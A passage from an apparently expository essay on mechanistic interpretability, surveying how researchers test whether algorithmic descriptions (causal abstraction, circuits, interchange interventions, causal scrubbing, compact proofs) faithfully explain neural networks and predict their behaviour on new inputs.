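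Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity can therefore reflect a partial similarity, such as that between two different ways of sorting.

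Sun and Toneva then studied indirect object identification, the task with the sentence about John and Mary. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes shared a circuit for this task, and that Pythia models shared a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

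If this test is reliable, researchers could analyse a small model and apply the result to a larger one that shares its interpretation. But they would still need to know which components belong to the circuit to make the variants. The score also depends on how different the variants are. If the changes were very slight, a network's own variant would be closer nearly every time, even if the other network used the same algorithm. And because the test compares activations, it could miss differences in how two networks process similar representations, which might occur in some networks with onion representations.

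Sun and Toneva accept that equivalence is relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and argue that a definition must specify one. At the most detailed level, only identical networks would be equivalent, and if any alignment map were allowed, almost all networks for a task would be.

### Addition in large language models

Unlike networks trained only on modular addition, language models learn to add incidentally, from text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reached apparently opposite conclusions about how these models add. Both papers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the disagreement isn't simply due to a difference between models.

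Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 hidden units in each middle and late layer are enough for most of a model's arithmetic. Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. With the prompt "226 − 68 =", one unit in Llama3-8B responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second unit raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of those between 140 and 160. Then 158 is the only number whose score all three units raise.

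Using criteria set by hand, they classified 91% of the most important units as rules of this kind. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Other rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off units from several of the rules that applied to a problem, and was close to zero in Pythia-6.9B after they removed 25 units per layer. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorisation.

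Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the models' representation of each number from 0 to 99 with nine quantities: the number's size, and a sine and cosine for each of four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the shape a helix because the size increases as the number goes round the circles.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it an addition problem and replacing the activations for the first number with the helix for a different number. They then measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations and 3.09 for a fit that used powers of the number instead of waves. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

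Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for *a* + *b* at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers' helices to that position, layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. They take the helix for the sum as compelling evidence that all three models in their study use the clock algorithm.

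That use of "clock" is looser than the one in the debate about modular addition. A helix for *a* + *b* shows that the model produces a rotated position for the sum, but the model might compute that position by multiplying coordinates, by using midpoints or by some other method. The helix is therefore better evidence of how the models represent the sum than of how they calculate it.

The two accounts of addition also conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that promotes answers ending in 8 could use the circle that repeats every 10, and a unit that promotes a range of answers could use the number's size. Several such units would narrow down the answer much as the waves do in McCracken and colleagues' algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

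In one sense, a single algorithm does describe how GPT-J adds, because the collection of heuristics is itself an algorithm: apply every rule, add up the support for each answer and choose the answer with the most. But Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models have a compact method like column addition, which works for numbers of any length, and neither study gives evidence of one. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of the additions below 100 right, whereas an exact clock would make no mistakes.

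These errors do not seem to come from missing rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had, on average, more applicable heuristic units than those it got right, but that these units together supported the correct answer slightly less strongly. An approximationist would expect such failures, since the rules are present but their strengths are slightly off.

A single algorithm for arithmetic in general is harder to defend. For each of the four basic operations, about 45% of the important units matter only for that operation. The helix also works less well on other tasks. On multiplication by 1.5, it raised the correct answer's score by 5.16, while a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.65.

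### Self-repair

The heuristics overlap, so removing one type often leaves the answer intact. One part of a network can also make up for damage to another. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied the language model Chinchilla 7B as it recalled facts, comparing each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the total effect of removing the layer. Removing some layers that made a large direct contribution had little effect, because other parts of the model changed their behavior to compensate. This typically restored about 70% of the original output.

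Suppose that a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer. If later layers add 7 points more than usual when we remove that layer, the score falls by only 3 points instead of 10. Someone who looked only at the final score would underestimate the layer's normal contribution. Chinchilla apparently developed such backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages them by switching off units at random.

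Some critics of causal analysis see this as multiple realizability within a single network. Interpretability researchers usually try to divide a network into parts, intervene on each part to learn what it does, and combine the findings into an explanation of the whole. The critics argue that if a network can produce the same behaviour by several routes, intervening on one route may reveal little about how the network produces it. They expect the problem to get worse as models grow, and doubt that this approach can provide the precise predictions that safety work needs.

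The natural reply is that redundancy can be described too. A hospital's wiring diagram includes the backup generator, so an engineer who knows about it understands why the lights stay on during a power cut. McGrath and colleagues found the compensation through interventions. On the interventionist account of causation, a layer's direct effect is the effect it has when everything else is held fixed, and a backup that switches on later doesn't change that.

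Some of the descriptions in this section already include redundancy. The pizza account explains why a network needs several circles and which sums will fail if only one is left. Nikankin and colleagues' account explains why removing one heuristic does limited damage and removing several does much more. McCoy and colleagues also allowed for redundancy in GPT-OSS when they edited later tokens along with the word they were moving.

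The reply is weaker as a defence of short algorithms. "It rotates the numbers and reads off the sum" may describe an undamaged network well, but it doesn't predict the effects of damage unless the backups are added, and there may be many. Twenty components that might replace one another can be removed in over a million combinations. Researchers can test only a small fraction of these, so they need regularities like the pizza algorithm's dependence on *a* − *b* to predict the rest.

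## How is the accuracy of a description measured, and how much is enough?

Many descriptions of trained networks fit only partly. GPT-OSS, for example, responded as a symbol system would to about 90% of McCoy and colleagues' edits. The consistency condition of causal abstraction can't be used to measure a partial fit, because it either holds for every intervention or fails.

### Approximate abstraction

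*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) replaces the all-or-nothing condition with a distance. Under that condition, intervening on the detailed system and then translating the result must give the same final state as translating the intervention and then running the simple model. If the two states differ, the distance between them is the error for that intervention.

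There are several ways to combine the errors into one figure:

- **Worst case.** Take the largest error for any allowed intervention under any background conditions, such as the input.
- **Expected error.** For each intervention, average the error over the background conditions, weighted by their probability. Then take the intervention with the largest average.
- **Chance of a serious error.** Choose a size of error that matters and find the probability of an error at least that large, again for the worst intervention.

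The average error, the worst error and the chance of an error can differ widely for the same description. In an example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the detailed system adds whole numbers, the simple model adds only multiples of ten, and the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 14 + 13 = 27, the rounded sum is 20, and the simple model also gives 10 + 10 = 20. For 17 + 18 = 35, the rounded sum is 30, but the simple model gives 10 + 10 = 20. The simple model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of their 100 combinations, and is otherwise correct. The average error is therefore 4.5, the worst is 10, and the chance of an error is 45%.

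Beckers and colleagues let the user choose the distance. A researcher who doesn't care about one variable can give it a weight of zero, so that mistakes about it don't affect the score. They also let the average depend on how people are likely to carry out an intervention. Someone setting a room to 70°F won't superheat one corner and freeze the rest to reach that average, so a theory of room temperature needn't cover that case. Interchange interventions are similarly restricted to activations that the network produces on some input.

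### One network with several error rates

The hand-built equality network is simple enough to calculate all of this exactly. Its output is ReLU(|D₁ − D₂| − 0.99(D₁ + D₂)), where D₁ and D₂ are the differences within the two pairs, and anything above 0 means no. If D₁ is the larger difference, the total before the ReLU is

D₁ − D₂ − 0.99D₁ − 0.99D₂ = 0.01D₁ − 1.99D₂

This is above 0 when D₂ is less than D₁/199, or about 0.5% of D₁. The answer "no" is then correct only if D₂ is exactly 0. The network therefore gets (0, 1, 0.5, 0.504) wrong but (0, 1, 0.5, 0.506) right.

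Suppose that we draw all four items uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that the difference within a pair is below *t* is then 2*t* − *t*². We set *t* to D₁/199, average over the possible values of D₁, and double the result because either pair can have the smaller difference. The error rate is

4/(3 × 199) − 1/(3 × 199²) ≈ 0.0067

or about one input in 150. Other ways of choosing the inputs give other rates:

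| Inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Every item is 0 or 1 | 0% |
| Each pair matches half the time, and the items are otherwise uniform | 0.17% |
| All items are uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.67% |
| Items chosen so that D₂ is above 0 but below D₁/199 | 100% |

The worst case in each of the last three rows is a completely wrong answer. If we swap the activations of the first pair's units between two uniformly drawn inputs, the new D₁ has the same distribution as the old one, so the network still disagrees with the comparing algorithm 0.67% of the time.

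Another, less obvious flaw of the uniform average is that two numbers drawn in this way are practically never equal, so the correct answer is always yes. On these inputs, "it always answers yes" fits the network exactly as well as "it compares the pairs". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write 0.99 as 1 − ε in their version of the network. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the average error to about a tenth and leaves the worst case unchanged. If ε is 0, the average error on uniform items disappears because the network answers yes to everything, even when only one pair matches.

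Measuring the error on the output number instead of the answer can also make it look small. For items between 0 and 1, the output is at most 0.01 when it should be 0, but the network's correct "no" outputs are also at most 0.01.

### What 70% can mean

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average too. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask what to conclude if 70% of the interventions succeed. The algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a completely misleading account of the network.

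How much accuracy is enough depends partly on what a worthless description would score. Suppose a group of units in an accurate network has no effect on its answer. Swapping those units doesn't change the network's answer, so the network agrees with the algorithm whenever the swap leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged too. If 70% of the swaps in the test leave the algorithm's answer unchanged, a description that relies on those useless units gets an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70%.

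The same IIA can also result from very different patterns of failure. Suppose two-thirds of the swaps between pairs of 1,000 inputs succeed. The successes might all be among the same 817 inputs, in which case the algorithm is perfect for most of the task. Or the inputs might fall into three equal groups, with swaps succeeding only between different groups, so that no set of more than three inputs is free of failures.

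Breaking a score down by type of input can show where a resemblance is strongest, which an overall score cannot. Sun and Toneva used their congruity measure to compare how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it labels parts of speech. The score over all tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation, where grammar matters most. For articles and prepositions, it was no different from the overall score.

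### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues propose to stop requiring one algorithm to cover every input. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used distributed alignment search to look in each of its twelve layers for seven possible intermediate values: the three numbers, the three sums of two numbers, and the total.

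Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total matched. In the layers between, all the other candidates matched partially. The sum of the first two numbers matched better than the other partial sums, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has access to the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second.

The total had perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every layer, even where the network had not yet added anything. The search could use 256 dimensions, enough to hold everything about the input that affects the answer, and replacing all of that with values from another input produces the other input's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call a description containing only the total the trivial model, because it leaves out how the network reaches the total. A description can therefore be perfectly faithful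 without explaining the computation, so they also measure its strength, the share of inputs for which it uses something other than the trivial model.

To combine algorithms, they set a minimum IIA and search for the largest group of inputs on which some algorithm reaches it. They repeat the search on the remaining inputs with the other algorithms, and assign any inputs still left over to the trivial model. In the addition task, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum was between 90% and 100%.

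The clearest figures come from a second task, working out whether expressions such as "not (not X and Y)" are true. There are only 64 inputs. The network might evaluate the brackets first, or it might move the outer "not" inside them to get "X or not Y". At layer 10, the results were:

| Minimum IIA | Inputs covered by one algorithm | Inputs covered by a combination |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about half at most | 75% and 88% in two examples |
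| 80% | all | all |

In this task, a minimum accuracy of 80% sounds respectable but is too low for the test to distinguish between the candidate algorithms, because every one of them covers everything at that threshold. Raising the minimum to 100% lets the test tell them apart.

The gain from combining algorithms comes partly from how the search works. It starts with the largest group of inputs that any single algorithm can explain, so adding further groups can only increase the coverage. It also checks swaps only between inputs assigned to the same algorithm. And it chooses the groups from the results, so a group may be only a list of inputs on which an algorithm happened to work. Pîslar and colleagues give the example of an imaginary network that adds in a different order depending on whether the first number is small, medium or large. Groups that followed a rule like that would be much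 better evidence that the network switches between procedures.

### How much of the performance a circuit recovers

Researchers who propose a circuit usually disable the rest of the network and measure how much performance remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for the task with John and Mary. Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. They measured the margin by which the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's. The full model's average margin was 3.56, and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, so the circuit recovered about 87% of the margin.

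An average margin can hide large differences between sentences. Suppose the full model has a margin of 4 on each of two sentences, and a circuit has margins of 7 and 0. The circuit recovers 87.5% of the average margin, although it scores both names equally in the second sentence. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which published circuits differed most from the full model. They found that the circuit for John and Mary failed to match the model on some ordinary sentences from the task.

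A higher percentage is not always better. Some heads in this circuit lower the score of the right name. Leaving them out could raise the margin above the full model's but would make the circuit a worse description of the model. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model had similar effects, and whether each component in the circuit was needed. The tests supported the circuit overall but also exposed gaps.

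The score also depends on what "disable" means. Researchers may set an activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or replace it with its value on another input. Suppose a network answers yes if two numbers add up to more than 6. The circuit supplies 2 when the answer should be yes and 0 when it should be no, and the rest of the network always supplies 5. If we replace the rest with its average, which is also 5, the circuit is always right. If we set it to zero, the total is at most 2, so the circuit always answers no.

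Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined such choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, including whether to disable whole components or only the connections between them. They found that published scores are highly sensitive to changes in method that seem insignificant. They conclude that the scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the way the rest of the model is disabled determines what the circuit has to do. For instance, if the rest is set to its average over sentences like the one about John and Mary, it can still signal that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. If the rest is set to zero, the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next.

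Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) deal with some of these problems in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They score circuits over a range of sizes, so nobody has to pick a single size and cutoff. They also measure separately how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the full model. A common benchmark makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't settle which way of disabling components is right.

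### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests a change that should alter the answer. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) proposed a complementary test, causal scrubbing, which makes changes that should not matter if the description is correct. Suppose that, according to the description, some units record only whether the first pair matches. Replacing their activations with those from any other input with the same match or mismatch in its first pair should then leave performance unchanged. The score is usually the share of performance the network keeps, where 100% means no drop and 0% means performance at a baseline such as guessing.

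This test would catch a description that leaves out something the network relies on, but it can't reject one in which every detail of every activation matters. Such a description allows no replacements, so it gets a perfect score. Like IIA, the score therefore has to be read together with some measure of how much the description claims.

Causal scrubbing can also miss errors that balance out. Suppose we scrub the hand-built equality network on uniform items, replacing the activations for both pairs. Both pairs nearly always differ, so the replacements can come from almost any other inputs. The new values of D₁ and D₂ have the same distribution as the old ones, so the scrubbed network is still wrong 0.67% of the time. The description "it compares the pairs" therefore gets a perfect score, even though the scrubbed network usually makes its mistakes on different inputs from the original. We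 would have to compare the two networks' answers input by input to notice this.

### Descriptions that yield a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a more demanding standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask whether a description helps to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Running the network on every input would prove this without any understanding of the network, but if each input is four numbers that can each take 64 values, that requires 16,777,216 runs. A good description should allow a much shorter proof, because it shows which inputs the network treats alike.

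Suppose, for example, that the equality network's items are whole numbers from 0 to 199, which allows 1.6 billion inputs. The network can go wrong only if the smaller difference is above 0 and less than 1/199 of the larger. This never happens, because a smaller difference above 0 is at least 1 and the larger is at most 199. That short argument proves that the network is right on all 1.6 billion inputs. If the items can go up to 200, the proof fails and the network gets some inputs wrong, such as 0, 200, 0 and 1.

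Gross and colleagues worked with small Transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They wrote 102 computer-checked proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 training runs. They measured each proof's length and how close the accuracy it guaranteed came to the network's real accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful descriptions led to better guarantees. These measurements quantify the trade-off between brevity and accuracy, and each proof covers every input in its scope, including awkward ones.

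The method has trouble with small deviations that have no obvious pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 point, and the description leaves out 20 contributions, each of which might raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If their signs are random, together they typically change the lead by about 0.45, and the right answer usually stays ahead. But a proof has to cover the case where all 20 lower the lead, by 2 points in total, so it can't guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the description is wrong, or that it is right about the main process and the rest is hard to bound. Extending the method to large language models would involve far more of these small deviations.

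### Is there a right threshold?

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count a model as an approximate abstraction if its score passes a cutoff, but they don't set the cutoff. They think the right measure depends on the situation. For safety, we might need a perfectly faithful description of how a system handles some inputs but accept a less faithful one for others.

This seems right, and it means that no general threshold, such as 90%, makes a description accurate enough. The only two scores with a fixed meaning are an exact match and the score that a worthless description would get on the same test. Between them, the acceptable error depends on how much harm mistakes do and on who chooses the inputs. One wrong answer in 150 may be tolerable if the inputs arrive at random and mistakes do little harm, but that error rate offers no protection against someone who can look for inputs like 0, 1, 0.5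 and 0.504.

Statistical tests don't supply the missing cutoff either. Sun and Toneva calculate 95% confidence intervals for their congruity scores, which help show whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance. Even with enough samples to be sure that a score is 0.71 rather than 0.70, we still wouldn't know whether 0.71 is high enough.

A cutoff for accuracy alone would also be too easy to pass. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that follows an algorithm except on one pair of items. A second algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. We can make any description more accurate by adding exceptions until it becomes a look-up table for the network's behaviour. An accuracy score therefore means little unless we also know how long the description is, how many inputs it covers, or how much it claims about the steps between input and output.

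What the unexplained part contains also matters. It may be harmless noise, an error in the researchers' alignment (as some of the mismatches in GPT-OSS may have been), or a second procedure that takes over for some inputs. It may also be rare but important behaviour. If a network does something dangerous on one input in 10,000, a description that omits this can still be right 99.99% of the time on a random sample. The score would be almost the same if the omitted behaviour were trivial, so researchers have to examine the failures as well as count them.

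In the equality network, the cases where "it compares the pairs" fails lead to a better description. In all of them, one difference is tiny compared with the other, and a rule of about the same length accounts for them: the network outputs "no" if the smaller difference is less than 1/199 of the larger, and "yes" otherwise. On binary items, this rule gives the same answers as comparing the pairs. On all other numbers, it matches the network exactly, including on the 0.67% of uniform inputs where the first description is wrong.

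## Does the description predict behaviour on new inputs?

Most of the scores discussed so far come from the same kind of inputs that researchers used to find the description. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a contrived map is enough for a network to implement an algorithm, but they think a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do with new inputs and after further training.

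They think a map that satisfies the consistency condition would be about as much as we could ask for if we wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one network at one moment. But researchers almost always see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, on tasks that are usually open-ended and often imprecisely defined.

### From faces to arrows

Suppose a child solves the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. One possible explanation is that the child compares the shapes, compares the facial expressions, and then checks whether the two results agree. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, this explanation predicts success when arrows replace the faces. The variable *B*₂, which recorded whether the expressions matched, should now record whether the arrows point the same way, and everything else should work as before.

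If the child fails with the arrows, Geiger, Harding and Icard would conclude that the original test did not show the general ability. At best, *B*₂ represented sameness within some limited domain, such as faces.

### Native and foreign variables

The hand-built networks show why the choice of map matters for predicting behaviour on new inputs. The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* guarantees a map under which even the look-up network implements the pair-comparing algorithm on the sixteen binary inputs. If the items can also take the value 2, the description "it compares the pairs" predicts a yes on the input 0022, because both pairs match.

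In the comparing network (the version with the 0.99 terms), the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 0) on 0022, just as it is on 0011. The original map already maps these activations to two matching pairs, and the network correctly outputs yes. It is also correct on every other input made of 0s, 1s and 2s.

In the look-up network, 0022 switches on the row units for 0011, 0111, 1011 and 1111 at once. Two of these are "no" rows, so the output is 2 and the answer is no. The contrived map gave each input a serial number, and 0022 doesn't have one. Extending the map wouldn't help, because the algorithm's answer is yes and the network's is no. The network never computed whether a pair matched, so its success on the sixteen inputs was no reason to expect success on others.

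Geiger, Harding and Icard call the variables in the first case "native" to how the system works and those in the second "foreign" to it. The network's own weights convert a new item into the right value when the variables are native, but the map has to do this when they are foreign, and whoever built the map may not have allowed for the new item.

They also give a reason to expect short algorithms to predict well. The principles that let us describe a task briefly may resemble those an effective learner uses to solve it, and there is evidence that people and neural networks tend to learn compressible solutions. This is a reason to try simple algorithms first, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network has learned one.

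### After further training

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue for the part of their proposal about further training, but do not test it. For example, suppose we attach a new output unit to the first hidden layer of each network and train only that unit's weights, starting from 0. The unit should output 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs. The training examples are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001.

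In the comparing network, each example activates a different one of the four hidden units. Training therefore sets the weights to 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the new output is correct on all sixteen binary inputs. In the look-up network, each example also activates one unit, but no other binary input activates that unit. The remaining twelve weights stay at 0, so the network outputs "match" for the other twelve inputs and is wrong on six of them.

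Someone who believed both networks compare the pairs would predict the first result correctly and the second incorrectly. The prediction also depends on how the network learns, and no map from a trained network to an algorithm includes this information. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this, and think that explanations of a system's behaviour over time will have to take into account how it learns.

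### Simplified copies that go wrong

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified copies still match the original when the inputs change.

Researchers trained small Transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The networks did this perfectly on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets and almost perfectly on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

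Friedman and colleagues then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the network attends to. A copy of the network with only four dimensions left in these vectors made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns its predictions diverged considerably, and anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the network. Another copy, which attended only to the highest-scoring bracket, matched the network on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so anyone who relied on it there would have overestimated the network.

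The four-dimensional copy probably failed because it kept only coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These may be enough for familiar strings, while the original network uses finer distinctions to handle new ones. Even an eight-dimensional copy did badly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

The same problem appeared in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified copies matched these networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head, the copy agreed with the network on 75% of the characters in these repeated names in Java, and on as few as 61% in the other languages.

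*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) followed this up by testing a network that had to identify an easy and a hard feature of its input. Keeping only the two main directions of its activations preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance unless at least four directions were kept. A feature can therefore matter a great deal while accounting for little of the variation in the activations, so the variation that the tensor product formula leaves out may also matter.

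These experiments used small networks and simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might reduce the gap. But the simplification could still omit features that vary little.

### Predicting which answers are right

Variables found by intervention have done better. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used them to predict whether a language model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt was correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

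- working out who receives the object in sentences like the one about John and Mary;
- judging whether a price lies between two others;
- naming the country that a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions;
- hiding any knowledge of Harry Potter when told to.

They compared several methods. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own output. Another trains a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, using the activations at the end of the prompt. Their own best method, counterfactual simulation, goes as follows for John and Mary:

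1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary sentences to find the directions that record whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on the new sentence and record its value in those directions.
3. Insert that value into several ordinary sentences that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the model then gives the name that the algorithm predicts. A higher count suggests that its answer to the new sentence is right.

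The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for one change to each task, with the best of four versions of the confidence measure:

| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names for the characters | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
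| Another currency symbol | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Question about the city in another language | 90% to 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| A fifth option, "The correct answer is A" | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 97% to 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested. In a further test, the prompt contained two example cities from one country, followed by a question about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. Examples from Suriname made the model much less accurate, and the score for confidence fell to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

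The result for Chinese names also fits the distinction between native and foreign variables. Huang and colleagues found the directions using common American names, and they were still informative for the names of ancient Chinese poets. By contrast, the flexible non-linear map in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* failed on names it was not fitted to. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and measures.

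Part of the advantage might come from the method rather than the variables. Comparing identical probes trained on different parts of the activations can separate the two. With Chinese names, a probe on the causal variable scored 0.81 and one on the background activations scored 0.54. But when the researchers reworded the task, the background probe did better, at 0.75 against 0.67. Huang and colleagues conclude that causal variables are the more robust predictors, which is true overall but not for every change to the inputs.

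Huang and colleagues also found that a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not guarantee good prediction. Some representations in early layers had an IIA close to 1 but predicted correctness on new inputs only weakly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. If two alignments have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues would prefer the one that predicts better, which applies Geiger, Harding and Icard's proposal.

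This prediction is still limited, because the method estimates whether an answer is right but not what a wrong answer will be. It also requires running the model on the new input and examining its activations, so it checks whether a known mechanism is still operating rather than predicting behaviour from the description alone. For John and Mary, researchers can work out the expected name from the new sentence, but then they already know the right answer. The method also requires someone to have found the mechanism beforehand. For the exam questions, the only known mechanism concerned the multiple-choice format, and the method's advantage there was small.

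### Right predictions for the wrong reason

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted how networks would behave on new inputs using only familiar ones. They trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The new strings, such as ")(", had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave different answers.

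All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on new ones they split into groups that followed different rules. In some networks, an attention head picked out the positions in familiar strings where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings.

When Li and colleagues switched these heads off, they found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule instead of supporting it. The natural explanation, that the heads detect bad nesting and cause the network to reject the string, is therefore false of those types, even though it predicts the right answers.

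Li and colleagues defend such predictions as instrumentalists, who hold that science aims to predict what we can observe and need not describe its hidden causes. They regard the heads as traces left by the network's algorithm. Such predictions can be enough to decide which networks to trust with unusual strings, but they are not enough to show that a network rejects a string because of what a particular head does.

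Geiger, Harding and Icard can reply that the map must pass the intervention test and the description must also predict behaviour on new inputs. But the interventions may have to cover new inputs too. Li and colleagues switched off individual heads and found that the effects on familiar strings were only weakly correlated with the effects on new ones.

### True but narrow descriptions

The criterion might seem unfair when a true description of a narrow mechanism fails it. For example, "it finds the matching row" is exactly how the look-up network handles its sixteen inputs, but that network does not generalise.

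But a description meets this criterion if it predicts the network's behaviour, even when the network is wrong. The full description of the row units correctly predicts the network's wrong answer on 0022. Early in training, "it has memorised the training pairs" was a good explanation of Nanda and colleagues' network, and it correctly predicted failure on other pairs.

On new strings, some of Li and colleagues' single-layer networks followed neither rule and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this for familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted half of the strings they had to reject. Li and colleagues suspect that a mechanism left over from early training was suppressed on familiar strings but not on new ones. A description could therefore be correct about how such a network handles every familiar string and still fail to predict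 how it handles new ones.

The best reply is to limit the description to familiar strings. It can still explain the network's behaviour on those strings, just as the child's *B*₂ might represent sameness only among faces. But researchers who study only familiar inputs can't tell where the description stops applying. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), detecting failures of generalisation remains a significant challenge for interpretability.

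### Choosing the new inputs

Almost any description will fail if the new inputs are strange enough, and a researcher who favours the description could choose easy ones. A description that passes one test may also fail another. For example, Friedman and colleagues' second simplification matched the network on new patterns but not on greater depths.

Huang and colleagues define novelty relative to how the task should be solved, not the training data, which researchers often can't examine. They change only what should make no difference to the answer, such as the currency symbol. The algorithm therefore helps determine which inputs are used to test it, which makes a failure harder to excuse afterwards. They also selected changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. This gave them enough wrong answers to detect, but their figures may not apply to prompts that vary in ordinary ways.

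Their principle works less well when the algorithm is in dispute, because which changes are irrelevant depends on the algorithm. Rearranging "()" as ")(" changes the answer of a network that checks nesting but not of one that counts brackets. In that case, the most useful inputs are those for which the rival algorithms give different answers, which is how Li and colleagues chose theirs. The input 0002 likewise distinguishes the two hand-built equality networks. The comparing network answers no because only the first pair matches, while the counting network adds up the items, gets 2 and answers yes.

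## Can a description that is false in places still explain?

The description "it compares the pairs" is wrong about the hand-built equality network on roughly one in 150 uniformly drawn inputs. It may still explain the network, because scientists often explain things using assumptions they know to be false.

### The ideal gas law

The ideal gas law relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of a gas to the amount of gas *n*, using a constant *R*:

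*PV* = *nRT*

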